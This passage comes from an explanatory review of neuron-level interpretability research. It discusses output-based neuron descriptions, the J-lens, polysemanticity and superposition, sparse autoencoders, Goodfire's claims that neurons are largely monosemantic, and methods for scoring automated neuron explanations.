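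A description then had to pass two kinds of test. The input test, which Avrahamy and colleagues later used, involved texts that matched the description and texts that did not. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model generated text. Using only the description, a judge then had to pick out that text from texts generated with other features amplified.

The usual descriptions often failed the output test. Descriptions made from output information did better on it, and those that combined both kinds of information did best on both tests. Output information also helped with "dead" features, which had never fired on any text in the probe dataset. The tokens that such a feature promotes gave clues to what might activate it, and the researchers used them to write inputs that activated some of these features.

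### One neuron, two Johns

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, defends describing neurons by their effects. It looks at what neurons contribute to the output to re-examine three reasons why many researchers gave up on interpreting neurons: a single neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs, the way a model represents a concept seems to change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons.

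Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. It is also active on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel, who is John according to tradition. On both prompts, the neuron adds "John" to what later layers receive. This effect is hard to infer from the inputs alone because their topics seem unrelated. An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron, of the kind that much earlier work relied on, does not mention John.

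The activation's sign matters here too. This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the neuron subtracts its output vector from the stream. If we translate the vector into a ranked list of tokens, the tokens at the top are the ones this neuron suppresses, whereas a neuron with positive activations would promote them.

To read output vectors, Shone and Dunlap use the J-lens, short for Jacobian lens, a technique that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed to identify the concepts a model is poised to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of gradients: it lists how fast each of several outputs changes with each of several inputs. The logit lens treats a neuron's vector as though it reached the end of the model unchanged. The J-lens takes later layers into account by asking what a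 small push along the vector does to the model's later predictions, averaged over a large and varied collection of texts:

score of token t = average over texts of (change in t's score / size of a small push along v)

Suppose a stream has two entries, the score of "John" is the first entry, and a later layer adds half of the second entry to the first. For a neuron that writes (0, 1), the logit lens gives "John" a score of 0, because the neuron adds nothing to the first entry. The J-lens gives the correct score, 0.5. If the later layer did this on only half of the texts, the J-lens score would be 0.25, which is the average effect, although the effect on each text would be either 0.5 or 0. Because the J-lens averages over texts, it can understate an effect that occurs only in rare contexts.

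Causal evidence also supports these readings. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the J-lens representation of one concept with that of another, the model gave a different answer when asked what it was thinking about.

With this lens, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so the neuron must add the same thing every time it fires, apart from sign and size. But a fixed vector could still combine unrelated concepts, such as "John" and "volcano", and the neuron would then promote "volcano" even when the text called for the name of a Gospel.

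The result undermines the inference that a neuron that fires on unrelated inputs has no single function, although this neuron does still fire on both password crackers and Gospels. The result applies only to effects that show up as concepts in the lens. An entropy neuron also adds no unrelated concepts, but its main effect is not a concept.

### Moving outputs between layers, and breaking facts

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. If each layer used its own code, the vector that means "John" in layer 28 could mean something else in layer 15, and a neuron's description wouldn't help interpret neurons in other layers. A shared code is plausible because all layers add to the same residual stream. But training could still have produced a gradual change of code, and several earlier studies had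 reported that representations change with depth. The finding allows for some of that change, since the meaning stays only roughly the same, and only across most layers.

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022) looked for small groups of neurons in BERT that express a particular fact. Setting the chosen neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 29% on average. After a relative drop of that size, a model that had given the right answer a probability of 80% would still give it about 57%, and would still get the question right.

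Shone and Dunlap similarly found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong. They add that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, and that the model recalls facts along several paths, each of which can be interpreted. The redundant version of network A resists ablation for the same reason, since it still gives the same answer as long as one path is intact. An interpreter can study the paths one by one, but is unlikely to find a single neuron that stores a fact and can be removed to delete it.

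### Using neurons to detect and to steer

If descriptions of neurons accurately capture both what activates them and how they affect later layers, they should be useful in practice. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests this in open-weight models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions and J-lens readings. No step needed labelled examples or further training.

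The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar texts did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with their output vectors changed the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. This difference makes sense because detection depends on a neuron's activation, which may miss many instances of a broad concept such as harm, whereas steering uses only the output vector, which the experimenter can add to the residual stream at any time.

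How much a steering result reveals about a neuron depends on the size of the push. The *Neuron Persona Library* records Qwen3-8B's replies to "Who are you?" when each of its 442,368 MLP neurons was pushed up and then down, one at a time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4%, the stated identity was someone or something other than an AI. For example, pushing up neuron 271 of layer 7 produced a self-introduction as a smallpox virus.

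The pushes started at 1.25 times the typical length of the whole residual stream and were reduced only if the reply was incoherent. A single neuron normally contributes a small part of the stream, so this tests the direction of its output vector under conditions that would hardly ever occur in normal use. Strong pushes also made the results unstable. About a third of replies changed when only the grouping of prompts in the computation changed, though 536 of 580 clear personas reappeared in reruns. These results don't show that neuron 271 detects smallpox, or that it has any part in how the model normally answers questions about itself.

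### Small circuits for grammar and capitals

Most behaviour depends on many neurons together. A circuit is a set of units and connections between them that accounts for how a model does a task. In the grammar task from the first section, Arora and colleagues found that a circuit of about 100 of the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B was enough to control the choice of verb.

To find the neurons, they used pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The secretaries near the cars" and "The secretary near the cars". For each neuron, they multiplied the difference in its activation between the two sentences by the gradient of the model's preference for one verb form over the other. This is the same estimate as for h2, except that the baseline is the neuron's activation on the second sentence instead of zero. They kept the highest-scoring neurons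 and tested them by ablation on 40 new pairs for each type of sentence.

A good circuit has to pass in both directions. If everything outside it is held at its average, the model's preference should survive, and if the circuit itself is held at its average, the preference should vanish. Arora and colleagues express the first as

faithfulness = (preference with only the circuit − preference with nothing) / (full preference − preference with nothing)

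where "nothing" means that every unit is at its average. A perfect circuit scores 1. The second test, completeness, uses the same formula with the circuit ablated and everything else intact, and a perfect circuit scores 0. The second test catches the redundancy problem: if a copy of the mechanism existed outside the circuit, the preference would survive the circuit's removal.

The paper also tests questions such as the capital of the state that contains Dallas, where the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The method picked out 257 neurons for this question. The researchers selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Steering five of the groups changed the model's top answer in the way expected from their labels. For example, when the "Texas" group was suppressed,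 the model named the capital of a different state. Steering the sixth group, "state", did not change the top answer.

According to its automated description, one neuron in the "say a capital" group fires on the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. In most of 50 questions about state capitals, scaling this neuron's activation alone to some value between zero and twice its normal level changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The description of the neuron's input is correct, but a reader could miss from it that the neuron helps carry out the second step of the reasoning.

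Choosing neurons by their effect on the output may also make their activations easier to interpret. In *do we need sparsity afterall*, a 20-hour exploratory study of Gemma 2 2B, comparing activations across prompts often became informative once it was limited to neurons that strongly influenced the output. Some of these neurons appeared to track an entity in the text, a pattern that was not visible when all the neurons were compared. A study this short can only suggest that the method is worth trying on other models.

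### When causes and effects give different answers

Judged by its inputs, the John neuron detects certain texts about password cracking and certain texts about the Gospels, but judged by its effect on the output, it detects that "John" should come next. The second description is shorter, explains why one neuron fires on both kinds of text, and fits Millikan's view of the frog, that the systems using a signal determine what it means. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also puts a neuron's function first and the similarity of its activating texts second.

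However, any neuron that promotes a word can be described as detecting "places where this word should come next", whatever texts activate it. The description is a claim about detection only if it predicts the activation. Two prompts are too few to rule out that neuron 2760 stays inactive for John Lennon, John Locke and most other Johns, in which case "John should come next" would describe the neuron's effect well but would not predict when it fires.

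Describing units only by their effects can also miss differences in what activates them. Network B's two hidden units fire on different inputs but have the same effect on the output, so a description based only on effects would not distinguish them. The John case has the opposite problem, since a description based only on inputs would split one function into two unrelated ones.

As with the frog's cell, whether to describe a unit by its input or its effect depends on what the description is for. Someone flagging harmful text mainly needs to know when a neuron fires, while someone who wants to explain or change a model's answer of "Austin" needs to know the neuron's effect. It seems best to use "detect" only for the input side and to report the effect as a separate claim with its own evidence. A description such as "fires on repeated text and makes the model less confident" is more useful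 than either half alone, and readers can see that testing one half would not confirm the other.

The difficulty of establishing what activates a neuron and what effects it has varies with depth. Early in a language model, a neuron often responds to a few tokens that one can list, but its effects pass through dozens of later layers. Near the end, its effects can almost be read as words, but its activation depends on most of the network. In the middle layers, both the causes and the effects take work to establish.

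## Units with several meanings

The John neuron fires on some texts about password cracking and on some texts about the Gospels. Interpreters call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several kinds of input that seem unrelated, and monosemantic if it responds to only one kind. Polysemantic units make a network hard to interpret even when someone has listed everything they respond to. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) explain in *Zoom In*, an essay on image classifiers, that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 connections between meanings, which nobody can consider separately.

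Units can seem to detect several things for different reasons, and some units that look polysemantic in this way actually detect only one.

### Why a unit might look polysemantic

Sometimes the concepts do not line up with individual units. If one unit of a layer detects dogs and another detects cars, the small rotation from the discussion of AlexNet changes the activations for a dog from (1, 0) to (0.8, −0.6) and those for a car from (0, 1) to (0.6, 0.8). Both units then respond to both concepts, even though the layer has as many units as concepts.

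A network may also have more concepts to store than it has units, so their directions have to overlap. This is called superposition, and it is one hypothesis about the cause of the polysemanticity that researchers observe in units, though the rotated layer is polysemantic without any superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes the two terms, which many people use interchangeably.

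Alternatively, the unit may detect a single concept that the observer has not thought of. A commenter on the same post imagines a neuron that becomes more active when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix. Both changes increase entropy, but an observer who had never heard of entropy would call the neuron polysemantic.

A unit can also seem to have several unrelated meanings because of the tool used to interpret it. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, describes a language-model neuron that fires on the Titanic. An automated tool attributed several unrelated functions to it. In many of those cases the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool missed because it examined only the preceding text.

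### Three concepts in two units

Superposition sounds impossible at first, because two numbers cannot record the strengths of three independent concepts. It works, most of the time, if the concepts are usually absent. Take a layer with two units whose activations can be positive or negative, and give three concepts directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To measure how much of A is present, a later unit multiplies the layer's activations by the entries of A and adds the products. If only A is present, the result is 1. If only B is present, it is

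1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5

Every other pair of different concepts also gives −0.5. This is interference, a false reading that comes from another concept. If the later unit is a ReLU, it turns the −0.5 into zero, so the reading is wrong only when concepts occur together.

| Concepts present | Activations | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
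| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a layer has two units for three concepts, each present in 1% of inputs independently of the others. If the concepts share the units, an arrangement called superposition, the layer goes wrong when two or more concepts occur together, which happens in about 0.03% of inputs. If each unit is reserved for one concept, the layer misses the third concept in 1% of inputs, over 30 times as often. If each concept were present in half of all inputs, the two arrangements would go wrong equally often. Superposition therefore causes few errors when concepts are rare, and most things that people have names for are rare in any large collection of text or pictures.

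*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes two opposing pressures. Applying a nonlinear function to each unit separately encourages concepts to line up with units, while the benefit of storing more concepts than there are units discourages this alignment.

In the example, the first unit has an activation of 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. The second unit's activation is 0 for A, positive for B and negative for C. If an interpreter counted poles instead of units, three of the four poles would have a single meaning, even though the layer is in superposition. A high share of poles with one meaning therefore does not rule out superposition.

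### Replacing units with learned directions

If concepts correspond to overlapping directions, an interpreter has to find the directions first. A sparse autoencoder does this with a second, much wider network. It computes an entry fᵢ for each direction dᵢ in its dictionary, and uses the entries to rebuild the original activations a:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · a + bᵢ)

rebuilt a = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here eᵢ is a list of weights and bᵢ a bias. Training adjusts all of them, and the directions, to make this sum small:

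(size of a − rebuilt a)² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises active entries, so the dictionary describes each input with as few directions as possible. For the layer with three concepts, a good dictionary would have the entries A, B and C. The interpreter then describes those entries instead of the two units.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues compared neurons with learned directions in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), using a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A rater who did not know whether an example came from a neuron or a direction scored explanations from 0 to 14, according to how confident, consistent and specific they were. The median score was 12 for directions and 0 for neurons. As Cammarata points out,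 a score of 0 means that the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron.

This result probably did more than any other to move the field from neurons to dictionaries. But 512 neurons are very few for a model that handles both Korean and web requests, so its neurons probably mix more meanings than those of a large model. Dictionary entries have also proved messier than their labels suggest. *The Story So Far*, a commentary on the Astral Codex Ten blog, gives the example of an entry that researchers took to mean "God" but that might fire on any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or on text with no apparent connection. The control with random transformers also showed that entries can score well in a network that has learned nothing.

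### Neuron 4e:55

The best-known polysemantic neuron is number 55 in layer 4e of the image classifier Inception V1. Olah and colleagues reported in 2020 that it responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They concluded that it was not detecting a feature shared by all three, because images optimised to activate it showed the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

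In October 2026, Cammarata, who co-wrote the essay, looked again at a grid of the neuron's top images, which he had seen hundreds of times, and asked what single thing it might show. thezvi quotes his answer in *I Can See Everything*: "it's not a cat and car neuron, it's a V-shape neuron." A cat's face tapers towards the chin, and the front of a car tapers similarly when seen at an angle.

Describing the neuron as a detector of V shapes explains its response to images that the description "cats and cars" does not cover. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while round shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so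 opaque after all* reports that a dobermann's face does not activate the neuron, although a dobermann resembles a cat much more than a pool table does.

These are good reasons to think that shape affects the neuron's activation, but they do not show that nothing else does. The whiskers in the optimised pictures from 2020 suggest that cat-like details raise the activation too. Cat legs may activate the neuron because a pair of them can form a V, but this would have to be checked. If the neuron detected only V shapes, a plain drawing of a V should activate it about as strongly as a cat's face with the same outline.

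Cammarata has since moderated the claim. According to Head Topics, a revision of 30 October says that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and presents the V shape as the feature they share. On this reading, both accounts are partly right. The 2020 list was accurate, but the conclusion that its items had nothing in common was wrong.

One neuron is too little evidence to settle whether superposition is common, so Cammarata also disputes the other main example in *Zoom In*. It is a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. *Zoom In* interpreted this as the network storing a concept in units that had room for it. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Olah in 2019, now argues that no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination. If he is right, the dog neurons were not storing it. In the example with A, B and C, two units can store three concepts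 only because a later layer can recover each one. Cammarata adds that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of the right kind.

Cammarata's experiments with the architecture are better evidence than either example. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original Inception V1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained versions with ordinary later improvements to the design, without changing the model's size or its training data, and judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easily interpretable. He repeated this over a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of units caused the mixing, it should have been worst in the smallest networks. Cammarata reports that it was not, and that their neurons instead covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

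One result in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) is consistent with this. The paper scored the channels in two layers of an image classifier for polysemanticity, and the median score in the later layer was higher than the scores of three quarters of the channels in the earlier one. This would be expected if deep layers learned badly, but also if they had more concepts to store, so the comparison cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Cammarata's retrained networks can help distinguish between them, though so far the judgement that their neurons are legible is largely his own.

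### Recursive generalization

Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" as an alternative to superposition. In his account, a neuron in training starts to detect things related to what it already detects, and can then extend to things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find the pairing of "iy" and "do it yourself" arbitrary.

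Under the superposition hypothesis, concepts share a unit because they rarely occur together, so the grouping has little to do with their meanings, whereas under recursive generalization they share it because the network treats them as similar. Cammarata also retrained the original Inception V1 and tracked the neurons he found hardest to interpret. He reports that they came to respond to neighbouring concepts rather than random ones.

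In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, Cammarata and his colleagues estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, often with small related ones. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and the team does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. thezvi repeats the case of a neuron in a frontier language model that at first looked like an exception. It fired mostly on "pr", but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali. Cammarata decoded the addresses and found "pr" words, and the Bengali also turned out to fit the pattern.

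Cammarata warns that the 90% share depends on how deep in the network one looks, on what one counts as one thing (for example, whether related idioms in two languages count once or twice), and most of all on how weak an activation has to be before one ignores it. A neuron for Donald Trump activates strongly for Trump and more weakly for MAGA hats and his associates. The Titanic neuron also activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines. When Cammarata considered only strong activations in sets of neurons he examined more closely, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but he describes those samples as relatively small. He thinks the exact number matters little and included it because early readers felt lost without one.

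Counting poles makes the figure hard to compare with earlier ones, which counted whole neurons. If 90% of poles had one job and the two poles of a neuron were independent, both poles would have one job each in 81% of neurons. Even in those neurons, the two jobs might be unrelated, as in the neuron for polarity and duration. Counting poles is still reasonable, because the sign of the activation separates the two jobs for later layers.

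Press reports compare the 90% with a 2023 result from a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, which found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. thezvi rightly objects that the comparison is not like-for-like, since the model, the tools and the standard all changed. A better comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the model with 307,200 neurons that the 2023 project studied. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so nearly all of the doubt concerns the judgement that a neuron has one main meaning.

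Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, makes this objection. According to IBTimes UK, he found the work interesting but thought it defined a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several examples still looked polysemantic to him. Recursive generalization does make it easy to define the term too loosely. If each offshoot only has to be related to the one before it, a long enough chain can connect almost any two things, and no neuron would count as polysemantic. "Do it yourself" is a short chain with every link visible. It is less clear that a neuron for the Titanic that also fires on steam engines should count as having one meaning, or how many more links could be added before it had two.

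### Goodfire's tests on a larger model

Tigges and colleagues published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* in November 2026 as a technical companion to the essay by Cammarata, one of the paper's co-authors. They describe neurons mainly by their function and concede that whether a neuron counts as monosemantic can depend on what one accepts as a single concept.

The model studied was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains many small MLPs, called experts. A router picks a few of them for each token, while one shared expert processes every token.

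They first tested how many activations matter. For each token and layer, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, its average prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's effect on later layers came from its extreme activations, those above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. An interpreter who ignores weak activations therefore misses little that the model depends on, which answers one of the worries about them. Haider and colleagues found that middling activations can occur with different concepts. Both results can be true, because an activation can carry information that has little effect on the output.

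For a neuron's strong activations, one study traced which earlier neurons drove the neuron and which later neurons used its output. The set of connections found on one input is called a subcircuit. Similar subcircuits were grouped into modes, each meant to correspond to one computational role. A neuron that fires on two kinds of text would have one mode if both used the same connections, and two if they used different ones.

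Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The others had only a few modes that mattered. One neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons are polysemantic.

An AI agent then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Passages written from the descriptions could also activate the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

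The most demanding test was simulation. The researchers ablated a neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and then replaced its strong activations with values that the judge predicted token by token from the description. They measured

share recovered = damage undone by the simulated activations / most damage that could be undone

and found a share of 73%. If ablating a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible replacement could bring it down by 0.008, the simulation would bring it down by about 0.006. This is a much better test than asking whether a description sounds right, because the simulated values have to be useful to the rest of the network.

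The 95% is less impressive than it sounds. If a neuron fires strongly in only 1% of passages, most of the passages that the judge picks out could still be wrong, for the same reason that most firings of the Monarch butterfly unit were wrong. Random text is also easy to tell apart from text that fits a narrow description. A judge who thought that the Colorado neuron detected any American state would still do well, and only texts about other states, such as Wyoming or Utah, would expose the mistake.

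Bolukbasi and colleagues found convincing patterns in random directions as often as in neurons, so results for neurons are most informative when compared with the same results for random directions. Tigges and colleagues include random directions among their baselines, and anyone repeating the work on another model should do the same. The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) calls for repeating the tests on gibberish, jailbreak attempts, and invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. People most need explanations for these inputs, and a description that works for encyclopedia articles may fail on them.

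### The number of neurons behind one prediction

The sparsity results come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning that every neuron processes every token, and six were mixtures of experts. The researchers allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model needed to keep for each token.

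Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it needed about 20 times as many. All four dense families followed the same pattern.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
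| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The 7.8% figure for Goodfire's own model also depends on how neurons are counted. It excludes the shared expert, which Goodfire's researchers left intact. If that expert's neurons are counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, keeping 12% was enough to stay within the same loss limit.

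The study also found that the experts' neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. In two mixture-of-experts models, the researchers grouped the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. A neuron that receives only tokens from program code will appear to detect program code whatever its weights are. The researchers have not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, so the finding may not apply to it.

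These results are consistent with the claim that a typical neuron has one main function. A larger model may need more neurons per token because each one detects something more specific. It might have separate neurons for the Titanic, for ships and for disasters where a small model has one. Cammarata expects neurons to be more specific in larger models. The study is, however, evidence against the hope that sparsity makes a large model's predictions short to explain. Arora and colleagues could account for a choice between "is" and "are" with about 100 neurons, but keeping a large model's predictions nearly intact on ordinary text takes hundreds of thousands of neurons per token.

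According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also objects that explaining some of what a neuron does is easier than guaranteeing a complete picture, and that the meaning of a combination may not be obvious from its parts. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Even if each neuron had a single clear meaning and an interpreter could read a list of parts for each token, the interpreter would still have to work out what 286,000 of them do together.

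### Neurons against other sets of directions

Even if most neurons can be described, some other set of directions might be easier to describe. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey and colleagues, 2025) compares the neurons of AlexNet with its principal components. The first principal component of a layer is the direction along which its activations vary most, and each further component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones. The paper concludes that explanations based on neurons reflected what the network computes less completely than those based on principal components, and were harder for people to understand.

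Principal components should have some advantage in completeness, because no other set of the same number of directions preserves as much of the variation. The result on understanding is more surprising, but it is compatible with the experiment of Bau and colleagues, in which rotating a layer of AlexNet destroyed most of its detectors. They compared the neurons with random directions, which principal components are not, and single units can be better than a random mixture but worse than a well-chosen one.

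Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared neurons with learned dictionaries in experiments on human perception. People found the visual patterns behind dictionary features easier to recognise than those behind neurons, especially in the deepest layers. This fits both the traditional view that deep layers have the most superposition and Cammarata's view that the deep layers of image classifiers learned badly, since a dictionary could separate the mixed patterns in either case. Both studies concern image models, so Cammarata's claims about modern language models could be true even if dictionary features were easier to recognise in every such comparison in AlexNet.

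In language models, the gap between neurons and dictionary features seems to be narrowing. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studies transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. Many of the learned features closely matched single neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions and similar activations. The strongest neuron activations explained most of the MLP's computation and were about as interpretable as the transcoder's features.

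The features that did not match a neuron are harder to judge. They varied when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start, and they did not match how the MLP's output changes with its input, but they included many interpretable concepts that no single neuron represents. They may be real concepts that the network spreads over several neurons, or useful summaries that the transcoder introduced. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* argues that a basic unit must account accurately for the model's activity and keep a clear meaning across different texts. It finds that neither neurons nor learned features fully meet both requirements, and proposes a new kind of unit for Gemma and Llama models.

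### Facts, and what counts as one concept

The right experiments would settle several of these disagreements. One could test whether a drawing of a V activates 4e:55 as strongly as a cat's face does, and another could test whether any later neuron in Inception V1 recovers the car from the dog neurons. The number of neurons that a model needs at a given loss can also be measured. Goodfire and inneratom-ai can both be right about it, because one reports a share in one model and the other reports how shares and numbers change with size.

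The dispute over recursive generalization is also partly factual, because the idea implies something about which concepts share a neuron. One could collect neurons with two apparent meanings, shuffle the meanings, and ask judges to match those that came from the same neuron. If superposition had grouped the meanings, the judges should do little better than chance. If they did much better, the groupings would not be arbitrary, whatever one called them.

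No experiment can settle whether "iy" and "do it yourself" are one concept or two. A similar ambiguity appears in *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), where researchers built two small networks that sort points in a plane into four quadrants, one with monosemantic neurons and the other with polysemantic ones. They point out that these labels depend on which features one treats as elementary. In coordinates turned by 45 degrees, the monosemantic network would count as polysemantic and vice versa, although neither network had changed.

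The method of counting can have the same effect. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, separate the meanings of a neuron by their causes. They take the inputs that activate the neuron most and compute how much each unit in the previous layer contributed:

contribution of unit j = weight from unit j × activation of unit j

The method groups inputs with similar contributions and replaces the neuron with one subunit per group. It divides the original weights among the subunits so that they always add up to the original pre-activation. Nothing is lost, which is an advantage over a sparse autoencoder. In the example used to explain the method, a unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans becomes three subunits, one for each.

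This works well for dogs and violins. For 4e:55 it would probably separate cats from cars, because ears and bumpers are likely to activate different units in the previous layer, even if the neuron uses both to detect the same outline. The John neuron would also get two subunits, one for each topic, although Shone and Dunlap count a single contribution, "John", for both. Counting by cause, by effect and by what the inputs have in common gives different answers for the same neuron, just as the frog's cell can be described as detecting either flies or small dark moving things.

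A study that reports the share of monosemantic neurons should therefore first state how it counted them, including whether it treated the poles separately and what threshold it used for weak activations. A broad description such as "V shapes" should be preferred to the list "cats and cars" only if it predicts something the list does not, such as the pool table, which nobody who believed the list would have thought to try.

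## Testing a claim about what a unit detects

To test a description such as "V shapes", a tester must first decide which inputs it covers, and descriptions in ordinary English often leave this unclear. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) give the example of a neuron in OpenAI's GPT-2 XL with the automated description "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". It is unclear whether this neuron should also respond to a question mark. They also found the vague phrase "related to" in more than 30% of the descriptions in the same collection. The tester must then choose which inputs to test and how to score the match, and a poor choice of either can make a wrong description look right.

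### Predicting activations from a description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, produced that collection by having GPT-4 both write the descriptions and test them. They repeated three steps for each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 MLP neurons:

1. GPT-4 receives a few excerpts that strongly activate the neuron, with the activation at each token, and writes a short description.
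2. GPT-4 then acts as a simulator. It receives the description and other excerpts, without the activations, and predicts the activation at each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

The correlation is

score = average of (real − mean real) × (predicted − mean predicted) / (spread of real × spread of predicted)

where the spread is the standard deviation. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, report that the excerpts came from 60,000 random pieces of text, each 64 tokens long, and that GPT-4 saw the top five for each neuron.

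Since the simulator receives only the description, a description that sounds good but predicts badly gets a low score. A stricter version of the test, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain in their lecture notes, puts the predicted activations back into the model:

ablation score = 1 − (change in the model's output with predicted activations / change with the neuron held at its average)

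A score of 1 means that the rest of the model works as well with the predicted activations as with the real ones, and 0 means that it works no better than with a constant. The simulation test of Tigges and colleagues uses the same idea. Ablation scoring took too much compute for so many neurons, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, after checking that the two scores roughly agreed.

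OpenAI reports in its summary of the same title that over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored badly. Neurons in layer 10 averaged only 0.147. The researchers also searched that layer for directions that were easy to describe. These averaged 0.718, but the search had optimised for this score.

A low score can also result from a weak describer or simulator. When Lee and colleagues used the weaker model GPT-3.5 to write the descriptions, showing it the excerpts in a more readable format raised the average score for random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. The format made no clear difference with GPT-4, but people still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. These scores therefore measure how well one automated method worked in 2023, and are only weak evidence of how many of GPT-2 XL's neurons have a describable function.

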